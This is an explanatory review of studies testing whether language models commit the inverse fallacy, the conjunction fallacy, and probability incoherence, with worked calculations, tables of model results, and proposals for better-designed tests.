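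Some authors also use the term for mistaking the likelihood ratio for the posterior odds, as *Comment on van Gemert et al* does in a dispute over expert reports on suspected child abuse. The two are equal only if the prior odds are 1, so this mistake amounts to ignoring the base rate. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* gives an example in which a database search turns up 100,000 guns, each equally likely to have fired a bullet, and the comparison with one of them has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. The posterior odds for that gun are only about 1 to 10, a probability of 9%, but a juror who took the likelihood ratio for the posterior odds would put the probability at 99.99%.

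### Telling the errors apart

A wrong answer can show which mistake produced it if the problem's numbers make different mistakes give different answers. The table compares the screening problem with two others. In the breathalyzer problem, from *Measuring people's covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations*, 10% of drivers are under the influence of alcohol, and the test is positive for 90% of them and for 50% of the rest. In the taxicab problem, a cab causes an accident at night and drives off in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies either color correctly 80% of the time says the cab was blue.

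| Answer | Screening | Breathalyzer | Taxicab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 7.8% | 17% | 41% |
| Repeating the prior | 1% | 10% | 15% |
| Inverse fallacy, P(E\|H) | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Ignoring the prior | 89% | 64% | 80% |
| Reversing the false-positive rate | 90.4% | 50% | 80% |

Kahneman and Tversky's taxicab problem is one of the best-known demonstrations of base-rate neglect. Franco reports that most people put the probability that the cab was blue above 50%, and some above 80%. But an answer of 80% cannot show that they neglected the base rate, because the inverse fallacy gives the same number. Someone who ignores the prior divides P(E|H) by the sum of P(E|H) and P(E|not H), which here is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1, so the answer is also 80%. The two errors give the same answer whenever a test or witness is equally accurate in both directions. If the witness still identified 80% of blue cabs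 correctly but called 40% of green cabs blue, the correct answer would be 26%, ignoring the prior would give 67%, and the inverse fallacy would still give 80%.

Several tests of language models share this flaw. The height puzzle Li and Rui gave their models has the same numbers as the taxicab problem, and one of Jhang's problems uses a test that is 90% accurate in both directions. The screening problem is better, but ignoring the prior and reversing the false-positive rate give answers barely one percentage point apart, so a rounded reply of 90% fits both.

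According to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), some physicians make another mistake. They report the difference between a test's sensitivity, which is P(E|H), and its specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative. In the screening problem this difference is 10.4 points, close enough to the correct answer of 7.8% for a lenient scorer to accept it.

### Chatbots in 2023

In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, Talboy and Fuller (2023) gave the mammogram version of the screening problem to ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and Google's Bard in March 2023. They repeated the test in August and added GPT-4. The prompt gave the figures as counts: 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, 8 of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the other 990.

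None of the five replies was 80%, the answer the inverse fallacy would give. Three were close to the correct 7.8%, and ChatGPT's second attempt was "around 40-50%", which matches no row of the table. In March, Bard answered 10%, explaining that 10% of women of that age have breast cancer. Talboy and Fuller count this as value selection bias, the tendency to answer with a number from the problem. It was not the inverse fallacy, though, because the number Bard repeated was the base rate, which it also misread, since 10 in 1,000 is 1%.

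Some of the correct answers may have come from memory. In August, Bard added 95/990 to 8/1000 and got 0.0953 instead of 0.104. It then divided 0.008 by 0.0953 and got 0.0783 instead of 0.084. These two errors brought it almost exactly to the textbook answer. Talboy and Fuller also tried a prompt without numbers, in which "very few" women have cancer and "some" women with and without it test positive. In March, ChatGPT's estimate was 7.7%. That figure can't be calculated from the prompt, but it is the answer to the famous version of the problem.

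The prompt without numbers also led to the reply that most resembles the inverse fallacy. In August, Bard assumed that a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and gives a false alarm in 20% of healthy women. It then stated that 80 of every 100 women with a positive result have cancer. We can't identify the error from that number alone because Bard had chosen rates that add up to 100%, as in the taxicab problem. Its wording suggests that it reversed the probability, since it went straight from 80% of women with cancer testing positive to 80% of women with a positive result having cancer. But this is one reply from an obsolete chatbot, which had been instructed to imagine being a human and to feel free to guess.

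*ChatGPT and post-test probability* (Weisenthal, 2023) tested formulas instead of numbers. Between May and July 2023, Weisenthal asked ChatGPT-3.5 for an example of using Bayes' rule to find the probability of A given B and C, then replaced the letters with Covid, a positive test and a cough. With letters, all 20 replies contained a valid formula. With medical names, 10 of 20 replies did not condition the test's sensitivity on the cough, and 12 did not condition the prior on it. When the prompt also used the terms "post-test probability", "sensitivity" and "specificity", those counts rose to 16 and 17, and four replies contained some other probability error. A prompt that set out the steps and forbade independence assumptions removed the errors about the cough, but one of 20 replies still had a wrong denominator.

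These errors are not the inverse fallacy. Leaving the cough out of the sensitivity assumes that the test works equally well with and without symptoms. Weisenthal cites a study in which a rapid test detected 92.6% of infections in people with symptoms and 78.6% in people without. If the false-positive rate is the same for both groups, using the wrong sensitivity changes the posterior odds by a factor of only 1.18. Weisenthal classes leaving the cough out of the prior as a clinical error, and it is not an error in probability if the formula includes the cough elsewhere. The experiment therefore shows that medical vocabulary led ChatGPT to follow medical habits in its formulas, but not that it confused P(E|H) with P(H|E). The experiment was also unlikely to reveal that confusion, because writing out Bayes' rule requires distinguishing the two.

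Weisenthal also did not score the arithmetic that followed the formula. In one reply marked correct, ChatGPT multiplied 0.9 by 0.08, divided by 0.15 and got 0.32 instead of 0.48.

The strongest evidence from that year concerns GPT-4. In *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023) gave it five cases that 553 clinicians had already answered, and ran each one 100 times in October 2023. One case was a formal question about a hypothetical test, for which the correct probability after a positive result was 2%. The clinicians' median answer was 95% and GPT-4's was 2%. GPT-4's average error was 0.04 percentage points, or about 4 points in total over 100 runs, so none of its answers can have been near 95%.

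GPT-4 did much worse on realistic cases. For a patient with possible cardiac ischemia (poor blood supply to the heart), its median estimate was 3% before testing, within the reference range of 1% to 4%. After a positive result, its median estimate was 69%, compared with a reference range of 2% to 11%. Going from 3% to 69% requires a likelihood ratio of about 70, while the reference ranges correspond to a ratio of 2 or 3.

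GPT-4 might have committed the inverse fallacy here by reporting the test's sensitivity, or it might have greatly overrated the test. Its estimates after a negative result are some evidence against the inverse fallacy. The probabilities that a sick person tests positive and tests negative add up to 100%, so a model that gave these instead of the probabilities of disease would give two answers with that total. GPT-4's median after a negative result was 5%, for a total of 74%. In another case, where the patient had bacteria in the urine but no symptoms, it answered 90% against a reference of at most 8%. Rodman and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for this error, which is that the question called the case a urinary tract infection and GPT-4 apparently accepted the label. Its estimate was already 26% before the test, when the correct figure was 1% or less.

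### Newer models

Direct tests of the inverse fallacy on models from 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, but other experiments give some indirect evidence. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved Jhang's problems from November 2026 almost perfectly. Some of those problems could not distinguish the inverse fallacy from base-rate neglect, but models that accurate were committing neither. Qwen3-8B copied percentages from Jhang's stories, which is an example of the inverse fallacy only where the copied number was P(E|H).

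The surgery experiment by Vitali and Banaji offers mild evidence against the fallacy in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model that committed the fallacy would have answered with the share of doctors who perform surgery. Claude's answers of 100% can't have been that share unless it thought that all doctors perform surgery. But both models assumed that no nurses do, so they could have solved the problem by elimination, without thinking about conditional probabilities.

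Other recent work could not have detected the error. The clinical prompts in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describe a patient and ask for the probability of a condition. They give no likelihood for a model to copy and do not ask for one, so an inverse fallacy would look like any other overestimate. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, focus on how a model's probabilities for "and", "or" and "not" statements relate to one another.

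The legal experiments are no more informative on this point. *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models respond to such testimony as people do, and *LLMs as jurors* (Yongjie, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated a mock-jury experiment with GPT-4o and other models. A resemblance to human jurors would not reveal the prosecutor's fallacy, because detecting it requires a case with a known probability of guilt before the evidence and a question about the probability afterwards.

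### What a decisive test would vary

A better test would vary the prior, the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate separately, since each error ignores different inputs. If only the false-positive rate in the screening problem rises, from 9.6% to 40%, the correct answer falls from 7.8% to 2%. Someone who ignores the prior would go from 89% to 67%, and someone who commits the inverse fallacy would answer 80% both times. If the false-positive rate stays at 9.6% and the prior rises from 1% to 10%, the correct answer rises to 48%, while the two wrong answers stay at 89% and 80%.

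As another check, the tester can ask separately for the probability that the patient is healthy. A model that ignores the prior would answer 89% for disease and 11% for health, which add up to 100%, while one that reverses both conditional probabilities would answer 80% and 9.6%, which add up to only 89.6%. In a courtroom version, the tester could keep the firearm comparison's likelihood ratio at 10,000 and reduce the number of possible guns from 100,000 to 1,000. The probability that the matching gun is the source should then rise from 9% to about 91%, but a model that mistakes the likelihood ratio for the posterior odds would answer 99.99% in both cases.

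The leading models would probably pass all of these tests when the prompt states the numbers, so some cases should require them to estimate the likelihoods themselves. The tester could ask for P(E|H) and P(H|E) in separate conversations and compare the answers. A close match would not by itself show a reversal, because Li and Rui found that GPT-4o's likelihoods and posteriors both followed how closely a person resembled the typical member of a group. The tester could also change the base rate, which should change P(H|E) but not P(E|H). If neither answer changed, the tester would still have to vary how common the evidence is among people outside the group. That would change P(H|E) for a model that neglects base rates but not for one that has reversed the question.

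## Do they rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts?

Language models generally answer the famous Linda problem correctly, but the leading models of 2024 usually failed new problems with the same structure. GPT-5, released in 2025, rated a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts in about a fifth of its judgments about an election, roughly a third as often as people did.

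The rule that these answers break has a two-line proof. Every case of A either includes B or does not, and no probability is negative:

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

P(A and not B) ≥ 0, so P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Both lines still hold if "given E" is added to every term, so no description of Linda can make her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The difference between the two probabilities is P(A and not B), the probability that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. When this difference is tiny, the two probabilities are almost equal, and a small inconsistency is enough to break the rule.

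### Why the Linda problem no longer tests a model

Bini and colleagues gave the Linda problem, in Tversky and Kahneman's wording, to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, 100 times each. All 400 answers were correct, whereas most of the students in the original experiment chose the conjunction. Llama 3 70B did this well despite giving mostly wrong answers to five of the study's nine other questions about beliefs.

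A model can arrive at the right answer in at least three ways:

- It can recall the answer, because the problem and its solution appear together in textbooks, articles and websites, and so in training data.
- It can have learned the rule that an added condition never makes a statement more probable, and apply it when it recognizes a conjunction.
- It can have coherent probabilities. Its estimate for "bank teller" would then be at least as high as its estimate for "feminist bank teller", even if nobody asked it to compare them.

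The original problem can't distinguish these, since all three lead to the same choice.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested whether models were recalling answers by changing the wording of 97 famous puzzles as little as possible while making the answers obvious. Their version of the Linda problem adds to Linda's description that she is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. The description states the second as a fact, so its probability is 1.

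Given two options, neither of them a conjunction, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) chose the bank teller. It called the question a version of the "well-known 'Linda problem'", quoted the original options and explained the conjunction rule. This was not a conjunction error, but it suggests that o1 answers the original problem at least partly from memory. It also shows that a model can explain the rule and still use it where it doesn't apply.

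Across all 97 puzzles, o1 solved 86.7% of the originals and 59.8% of the easy versions. GPT-4o solved 75.3% and 19.6%, and o3 (April 2025) solved 87.6% and 74.2%. These gaps probably exaggerate how often models mistake a new problem for a famous one, because the writers of the easy versions were told to check that large models still gave the old solution, and to try again if the models didn't.

For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also had models rewrite the easy version with a different setting but the same logic. All nine models they tested did better on the rewritten puzzles, with GPT-4o rising from 33% to 52% and o3 from 75% to 80%. This suggests that the models failed partly because they remembered the famous wording. But the way the puzzles were selected favored this result too, because a rewritten puzzle stayed in the set only if the model that wrote it could solve it.

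### New problems with the same structure

A better test of the conjunction rule uses problems that no model has seen. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, generated them from lists of occupations, diseases and celebrities and from short stories, with GPT-4 writing the added details. One example describes Kai, a community leader of Pacific Islander descent who is passionate about his cultural heritage. Is he more likely to be a law enforcement worker, or a law enforcement worker who participates in cultural preservation organizations? A second version replaces the added detail with an irrelevant one, that he learns to play the ukulele. (The ukulele is a Hawaiian instrument, so this particular detail isn't very irrelevant.)

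The shorter option is correct in both versions, so a model that uses the conjunction rule and makes occasional random slips should fail each version about equally often. Jiang and colleagues tested this on 400 pairs, counting the pairs in which a model got exactly one version right. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o failed only the version with the fitting detail in 360 pairs, and only the version with the irrelevant detail in 5. The test statistic is (360 − 5) / √(360 + 5), or 18.6, and a value much above 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Since GPT-4o failed at least 360 of the 400 problems with a fitting detail, it solved at most 10% of them.

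Another experiment put a worked example before each of 500 problems. The example was either the Linda problem or a rewritten version about someone called Bob, while the problems themselves stayed the same. The last column of the table gives the change in accuracy, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Failed only with the fitting detail (of 400) | Failed only with the irrelevant detail (of 400) | Change in accuracy when Bob replaced Linda in the example |
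|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 360 | 5 | +1 point |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 357 | 7 | −19 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 241 | 17 | −17 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 321 | 10 | −47 points |
| Mistral Large | 388 | 8 | −54 points |

Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B were also in the study by Bini and colleagues, where they always answered the Linda problem correctly. In the other study, Claude 3 Opus failed at least 241 of the 400 new problems with a fitting detail, and Llama 3 70B failed at least 321. The two studies used different prompt wording, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Most of the models' success on the Linda problem must have come from recognizing it.

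A worked example shows the same reasoning whatever the person in it is called, but it helped most models much less when it named Bob instead of Linda. The models probably recognized Linda's name and applied what they had learned in training about the conjunction error to the next question. Jiang and colleagues report a drop in performance for all models, but GPT-4o's was about 8 points and appeared only when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

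Famous names in the question itself lowered accuracy. In one problem, the model must judge whether Taylor Swift's first show on a 2027 tour is more likely to flop, or to flop while the tour still sells over a million tickets. On 100 such problems, replacing the celebrity with an unknown person raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 16 percentage points and Claude 3 Opus's by 18. The paper says the effect held throughout, but it was statistically significant in only 19 of 54 combinations of model and prompt. The effect mostly disappeared when the prompt included a worked example.

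After three worked examples, GPT-4o answered almost every problem correctly, with either kind of detail. The examples may have prompted GPT-4o to apply a rule it had already learned, as the word "compute" prompted it to use a base rate in the Jason test. But the shorter option is always correct in these problems, so a model could also get a perfect score by always choosing it. The strongest hint that Jiang and colleagues tried nearly states the answer, because it told models to consistently choose the single event. Mixing in problems whose longer option says "or" would expose this shortcut, since "a bank teller or a feminist" is at least as probable as "a bank teller".

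### Replacing the suggestive words

If a fitting detail misleads a model because of what the words mean, removing the meaning should help. *Meaningless is better* (Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr, 2024) tests this with a problem that Suri and colleagues wrote to avoid the familiar Linda text. In the problem, a woman with long hair and a colorful coat sits reading in the corner of a café, and the model must judge whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read.

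GPT-3.5, GPT-4 (through Microsoft's Copilot), Gemini and Llama 2 70B answered 20 times each, and none of the 80 replies was correct. Of these, 61 made the conjunction error by choosing the artist who likes to read. In the other 19, all from Gemini, the model declined to choose.

Chadimová and colleagues then replaced the suggestive words with meaningless strings, so the options became "X is b321" and "X is b321 who 4l5i". The models got 14 of 40 right, and 13 of 40 with neutral labels such as "type of occupation" added. Adding similar labels to the original wording left the score at zero.

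The models behind these totals differed widely. GPT-4 gave 10 correct answers out of 10 with the labels and 1 without them, while Gemini gave 0 with them and 10 without. GPT-3.5 got 3 out of 10 in both conditions, and Llama 2 always chose the conjunction. Since each group of ten answers comes from a single prompt, the average is weak evidence of how well the method would work on another problem.

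The failures are more informative than the average. Anyone who understands the conjunction rule can apply it to meaningless strings, and may find that easier because nothing distracts from the logic, but Llama 2 evidently didn't apply it. Resemblance to a stereotype can't fully explain the wrong answers, because most of the content had been removed, although the prompt still said that the hobby was "possibly linked" to what the person was doing. Models defended the longer option as more specific, more cohesive or having more content, which are good reasons to prefer a description but not to think it more probable.

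### Is the longer option sometimes a reasonable answer?

Some researchers argue that many people who choose the conjunction understood the question differently from how the experimenter meant it, and so made no error in probability.

In the Linda problem, listing "a bank teller" next to "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" can suggest that the first option means a bank teller who is not active in the movement. If A is being a bank teller and B is being active in the movement, the choice is then between "A and not B" and "A and B". The second is more probable whenever P(B|A) is above one half, so the usual answer, the conjunction, is correct under this reading if most bank tellers who fit Linda's description are active in the movement.

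Chadimová and colleagues list a misunderstanding of the word "and", which has more than one use in ordinary speech, among the proposed causes of the error. They cite work by Hertwig and colleagues from 2008.

"Probable" is ambiguous too, since people also use it to mean plausible or well supported. Suppose the description lowers the probability that Linda is a bank teller from 1% to 0.5%, and raises the probability that she is a feminist bank teller from 0.1% to 0.4%. The description then supports the conjunction and counts against the simpler statement, even though the simpler statement is still more probable. Someone who thinks the question asks which statement the description supports would correctly choose the conjunction.

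These readings probably explain some, but not all, of people's errors. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people to bet, more than half still chose the conjunction, even though a bet pays only if the statement is true, which leaves little room for reading "probable" as "plausible". Imannezhad and colleagues also cite several studies in which the error persisted after researchers tried to clarify the wording, including a 2004 study by Tentori and colleagues.

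The objection also applies to models, because they learned what words mean from text that people wrote. It could explain the main result of Jiang and colleagues even if a model's probabilities are perfectly coherent. Suppose a model takes "a law enforcement worker" to mean one without the added detail. Kai probably takes part in cultural preservation, so the model should choose the conjunction when the detail fits. It should choose the shorter option when the detail is irrelevant, because most people don't have a randomly chosen hobby. This is the pattern in the table.

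A misreading of "and" is less likely to be the cause. The café problem has no "and" between its two conditions ("an artist who likes to read"), and Jiang and colleagues joined the conditions in many of their problems with "because", "to" or "so that". Changing Linda to Bob in a worked example also seems unlikely to change how a model interprets the next question, unless the famous name itself leads the model to read the question in its strict logical sense.

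Even if the model's reading is reasonable, its answer can mislead someone deciding which of two outcomes to prepare for. A forecast with a stated cause, or a diagnosis with a typical complication, would look more likely than the same forecast or diagnosis alone.

### Asking for the probabilities separately

Asking for a separate probability for each statement avoids much of this ambiguity, because the statement is not set against another option that could imply "but not a feminist". Imannezhad and colleagues asked GPT-5 (August 2025 version) for such probabilities, using questions that Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues had put to Americans shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each participant gave 78 probabilities about whether Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win particular states, such as "Biden wins Ohio" and "Biden wins Ohio and Missouri". These questions have no well-known answers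 that a model could repeat.

GPT-5 answered all 78 questions in each of 553 sessions, giving 43,134 answers in total. In each session, it played a person with the age, sex, education and home state of one of the human participants. It was instructed to give first impressions and to answer as if the result were still unknown. It used its default reasoning level, medium, and could see only the instructions and the last seven questions and answers, a limit meant to imitate human working memory.

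| | GPT-5 | People |
|---|---|---|
| "A and B" rated above A, B or both | 18.8% | 58.5% |
| Share of those errors in which it was above both | 0.5% | 37.0% |
| "A or B" rated below A, B or both | 18.7% | 57.5% |
| Average gap from 100% for the two candidates in one state | 0.004 points | 24.8 points |
| Average gap from 100% for the four possible results in two states | 0.1 points | 125 points |

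GPT-5 was clearly more coherent than people, but an 18.8% error rate is still high for a rule with no exceptions. Some of these errors may be very small, because exceeding the less likely part by any amount counts. The model's average estimates imply that it gave Biden about a 32% chance in Ohio and 70% in Michigan. If Biden won Ohio, he would almost certainly win Michigan too, so the probability of winning both should be just under 32%. An answer of 33% would count as a conjunction error. Exceeding both parts would take a far larger mistake, an answer above 70%.

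Imannezhad and colleagues argue instead that GPT-5's errors don't come from random noise, because its results varied so little between sessions. They compare the errors to the predictions of an early "quantum" model of human judgment, in which thinking about one event changes how a person judges the next. Under that model, a person can rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts, but never more probable than both. The model also predicts that people who make more errors with "and" will make more with "or". The correlation between the two error rates was 0.97 across GPT-5's sessions and 0.03 across people.

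Ordinary probability offers a simpler explanation of that correlation. The addition rule says that

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

With 32% for Ohio, 70% for Michigan and 33% for both, the "and" estimate is one point too high, because it exceeds Ohio's. The addition rule then gives 69% for at least one of them, which is one point too low, because it should be at least Michigan's 70%. A model that follows the rule will therefore make an "or" error of the same size whenever it makes an "and" error, which would also explain why the two rates are almost identical. Imannezhad and colleagues warn that the correlation might arise because GPT-5 made so few errors.

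The limited memory makes the near-perfect totals of 100% less impressive. The questions about single states came first, and there were only six, so all of GPT-5's earlier answers were still in its memory as it worked through them. After giving Trump 68% in Ohio, it only had to subtract to get Biden's 32%. By the time it reached most of the conjunctions, those first answers were no longer in its memory, so it could not have checked the conjunctions against them even if it knew the rule perfectly. The researchers expected the size of the memory to have only a minor effect, but they didn't test other sizes.

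The result of the 2020 election was also in GPT-5's training data. To check whether this explained its low error rates, Imannezhad and colleagues ran 100 more sessions about the 2028 election, with unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates. The conjunction error rate fell further, to 12.9%, so recall of the result can't explain why GPT-5 made fewer errors than people. Its probabilities seem to have been close to coherent, with inconsistencies mainly where two of them were nearly equal. Confirming that would require the size of each error as well as the number of errors.

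## Do a model's separate answers fit together as one set of probabilities?

A model's probabilities often conflict when it answers related questions in separate chats, but they mostly agree when its earlier answers are in the same chat. On problems that supplied the relevant records, the most coherent models of October 2026 were off by only about two percentage points on average, even across separate chats. Other models had inconsistencies that remained when the wording changed.

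### Why updating needs coherent probabilities

Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that a supplier is reliable. It gives a 90% probability that a delivery will arrive on time if the supplier is reliable, and 50% if not. Let Z stand for a reliable supplier and X for a delivery on time. The law of total probability, which also supplies the denominator in Bayes' rule, combines the two cases:

P(X) = P(Z) × P(X|Z) + P(not Z) × P(X|not Z) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

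If the model answers 85% when asked directly about the delivery, it has given two probabilities for the same event, 78% and 85%. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.266 for 78% and 1.735 for 85%, so the two answers differ by about 0.47 in log-odds.

The conflict matters when the delivery arrives on time and the model has to update. Bayes' rule divides 0.7 × 0.9 by P(X) to get the new probability that the supplier is reliable, which is 81% if P(X) is 0.78 and 74% if it is 0.85. With 0.85, the probability that the supplier is unreliable comes to 18%, so the two posteriors add up to only 92%. Bayes' rule turns one coherent set of probabilities into another, but it doesn't give a single answer when the starting probabilities conflict.

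The traditional argument for coherence is about betting. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, give an example in which exactly one of events A and B will happen, and someone gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5. If they treat these as fair prices, they will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if A happens and 50 cents for a similar ticket on B. The two tickets cost $1.10 and return exactly $1, so the buyer loses 10 cents whatever happens. If the probabilities added up to less than 1, a bookmaker could make a sure profit by buying the tickets instead of selling them. A set of bets that guarantees a loss, called a Dutch book, exists exactly when the stated probabilities break the rules of probability.

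Anyone who relies on incoherent probabilities will value the same prospect differently depending on how the question divides it up. This is a problem even though few people would buy both tickets and most uses of a language model involve no bets. You can't tell from a Dutch book which probability is wrong. In the example, it could be the 0.6, the 0.5 or both.

### The same model in separate chats and in one chat

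Much of the work on coherence in language models follows *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024), which found that the models' judgments often broke the rules of probability, in systematic ways that resembled people's errors. When the models were asked for the same probability repeatedly, their answers varied most for middling probabilities and least near 0 and 1, as people's do.

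They suggest a parallel with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment. In that theory, a person imagines a few cases, counts how many fit and moves the result toward 50% to allow for the small sample. For example, someone might imagine 10 cases, then add one success and one failure. If an event's true probability is 20%, the average estimate is (2 + 1)/12, or 25%. If the event has two equally likely parts, the average estimate for each is (1 + 1)/12, or 17%. The parts then add up to 33% instead of 25%, which is incoherent even though each estimate is sensible on its own. The estimates for an event and its opposite would still add up to 100% on average, so the theory doesn't predict every kind of incoherence.

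Filbry and colleagues tested three rules with forecasting questions about politics, technology and markets:

- An event and its opposite must add up to 100%.
- Passing a harder threshold can't be more probable than passing an easier one.
- Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

They wrote 10 scenarios for each rule and gave them to Qwen2.5-32B (2024), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) and Gemma 4 31B (2026). When each question was asked in a separate chat, almost every model and rule combination had violations in more than half of the scenarios. Qwen2.5-32B reproduced the betting example exactly, giving a Democrat a 60% chance of winning the 2028 presidential election and a non-Democrat 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% probability that it would not. It also gave an 80% probability that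 Russia would control at least 75% of the Donbas, but a 60% probability that it would control at least 70%.

When the related questions came one after another in a single chat, violations fell to 10% of the scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but keep no common representation from one chat to the next.

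The violation rates for separate chats probably overstate incoherence. Filbry and colleagues counted any gap, however small, reasoning that a bookmaker can multiply the stakes. They also took only one answer per question, at a temperature that leaves some randomness in the output. A model whose answers average exactly 35% and 65% would fail the test whenever chance moved one of them by a point.

Some pairs are also not exact equivalents or opposites. One pair asks whether federal courts will "block" restrictions on mail-in ballots and whether they will "strike down" those restrictions. Courts can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen2.5-32B's answers of 70% and 60% may be coherent. (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 4 31B gave striking down the higher probability, which is wrong whether or not the two terms mean the same thing.) In another pair, the supposed opposites are Elon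 Musk being removed as head of Tesla and Musk still having the job in 2027, but he could also resign. These flaws can't explain a total of 123% for Taiwan, but they affect the count.

Subtracting the first answer from 100% may explain the good results within one chat, as it may for GPT-5's election answers. A chat that starts with 35% for a blockade of Taiwan would then give 65% for no blockade, while one that starts with 88% for no blockade would then give 12% for a blockade. The answers within each chat would add up to 100%, but the two chats' probabilities of a blockade would differ by 23 points.

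### Separating noise from lasting disagreement

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) measured the gaps in seven recent models and separated random variation from persistent disagreement. The experiment grew out of Scientist AI, a proposal by the safety organization LawZero for a system that could estimate a probability directly or by averaging over possible explanations. Such a system needs both methods to give the same answer.

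In one of Potash's problems, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the prompt includes the sources' track records. In separate calls, the model estimates four probabilities: that the plant will close (the correct answer is 30.7%), that one source, a newspaper, is careful (25.8%), that the plant will close if the newspaper is careful (11.4%), and that it will close if the newspaper is careless (37.4%). The correct answers obey the law of total probability: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash puts the model's last three answers into the same formula and compares the result with its first answer, in log-odds.

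In other problems, the task is to identify the fault in a machine from an inspection log, or to judge whether a claim with several linked parts is true from reports on each part. Most types of problem come in two versions, one with every probability given as a number and one with words such as "usually" instead.

A gap on one problem could be due to chance, so Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. Averaging the three gaps preserves whatever they have in common but leaves only a third of the variance due to noise, which Potash then subtracts:

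(persistent gap)² = average of (mean gap per problem)² − σ²/3

Here σ² is the variance between wordings. A noisy but coherent model should score about 0. Each model was given each wording only once, so σ also includes ordinary variation between runs.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) | Noise (σ) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
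| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

The average gap includes noise. It amounts to 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5's gap of 0.37 is the difference between 50% and 59%. The persistent gap is a root mean square, which gives large errors more weight, so it can exceed the average gap. It did for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was almost perfectly coherent on most problems and far off on a few.

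Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same average gap but probably need different remedies. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers should help. Much of Gemini's inconsistency stayed the same under every wording, so asking again would not remove it.

The average gaps come from only 90 problems and the persistent gaps from only 83 comparisons on 57 problems, so the intervals are wide. For example, Claude Opus 5.5's persistent gap of 0.00 doesn't show that the model is more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol.

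All seven models were nearly coherent on the source and machine-fault problems that stated every number, with average gaps of at most 0.055, though each of these groups had only five problems. Stating the numbers helped less when claims had several linked parts, where average gaps ranged from 0.01 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.38 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Six of the seven models had gaps of 0.11 or less when diagnosing faults from words, so verbal descriptions alone were not the main difficulty either. The largest gaps were on linked claims described in words, at 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

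A linked claim is a conjunction, true only if all its parts are true. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to give these claims too high a probability compared with their own answers about the parts, which resembles the conjunction error. Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to give them too low a probability. Potash takes this difference in direction as a sign that the failures come from each model's training and not from a shared habit of judgment. Most of the persistent incoherence also varied from problem to problem within a model, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount would not correct it.

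Potash also included a few problems about cause and effect. One gave records for 300 batteries from two production lines and asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67.35%, which is the success rate among the batteries that were charged slowly. That figure is too high because more of those batteries came from the line where slow charging worked better. The model's separate answers about the two lines were all correct, and combining them would have given the right figure, 60.5%.

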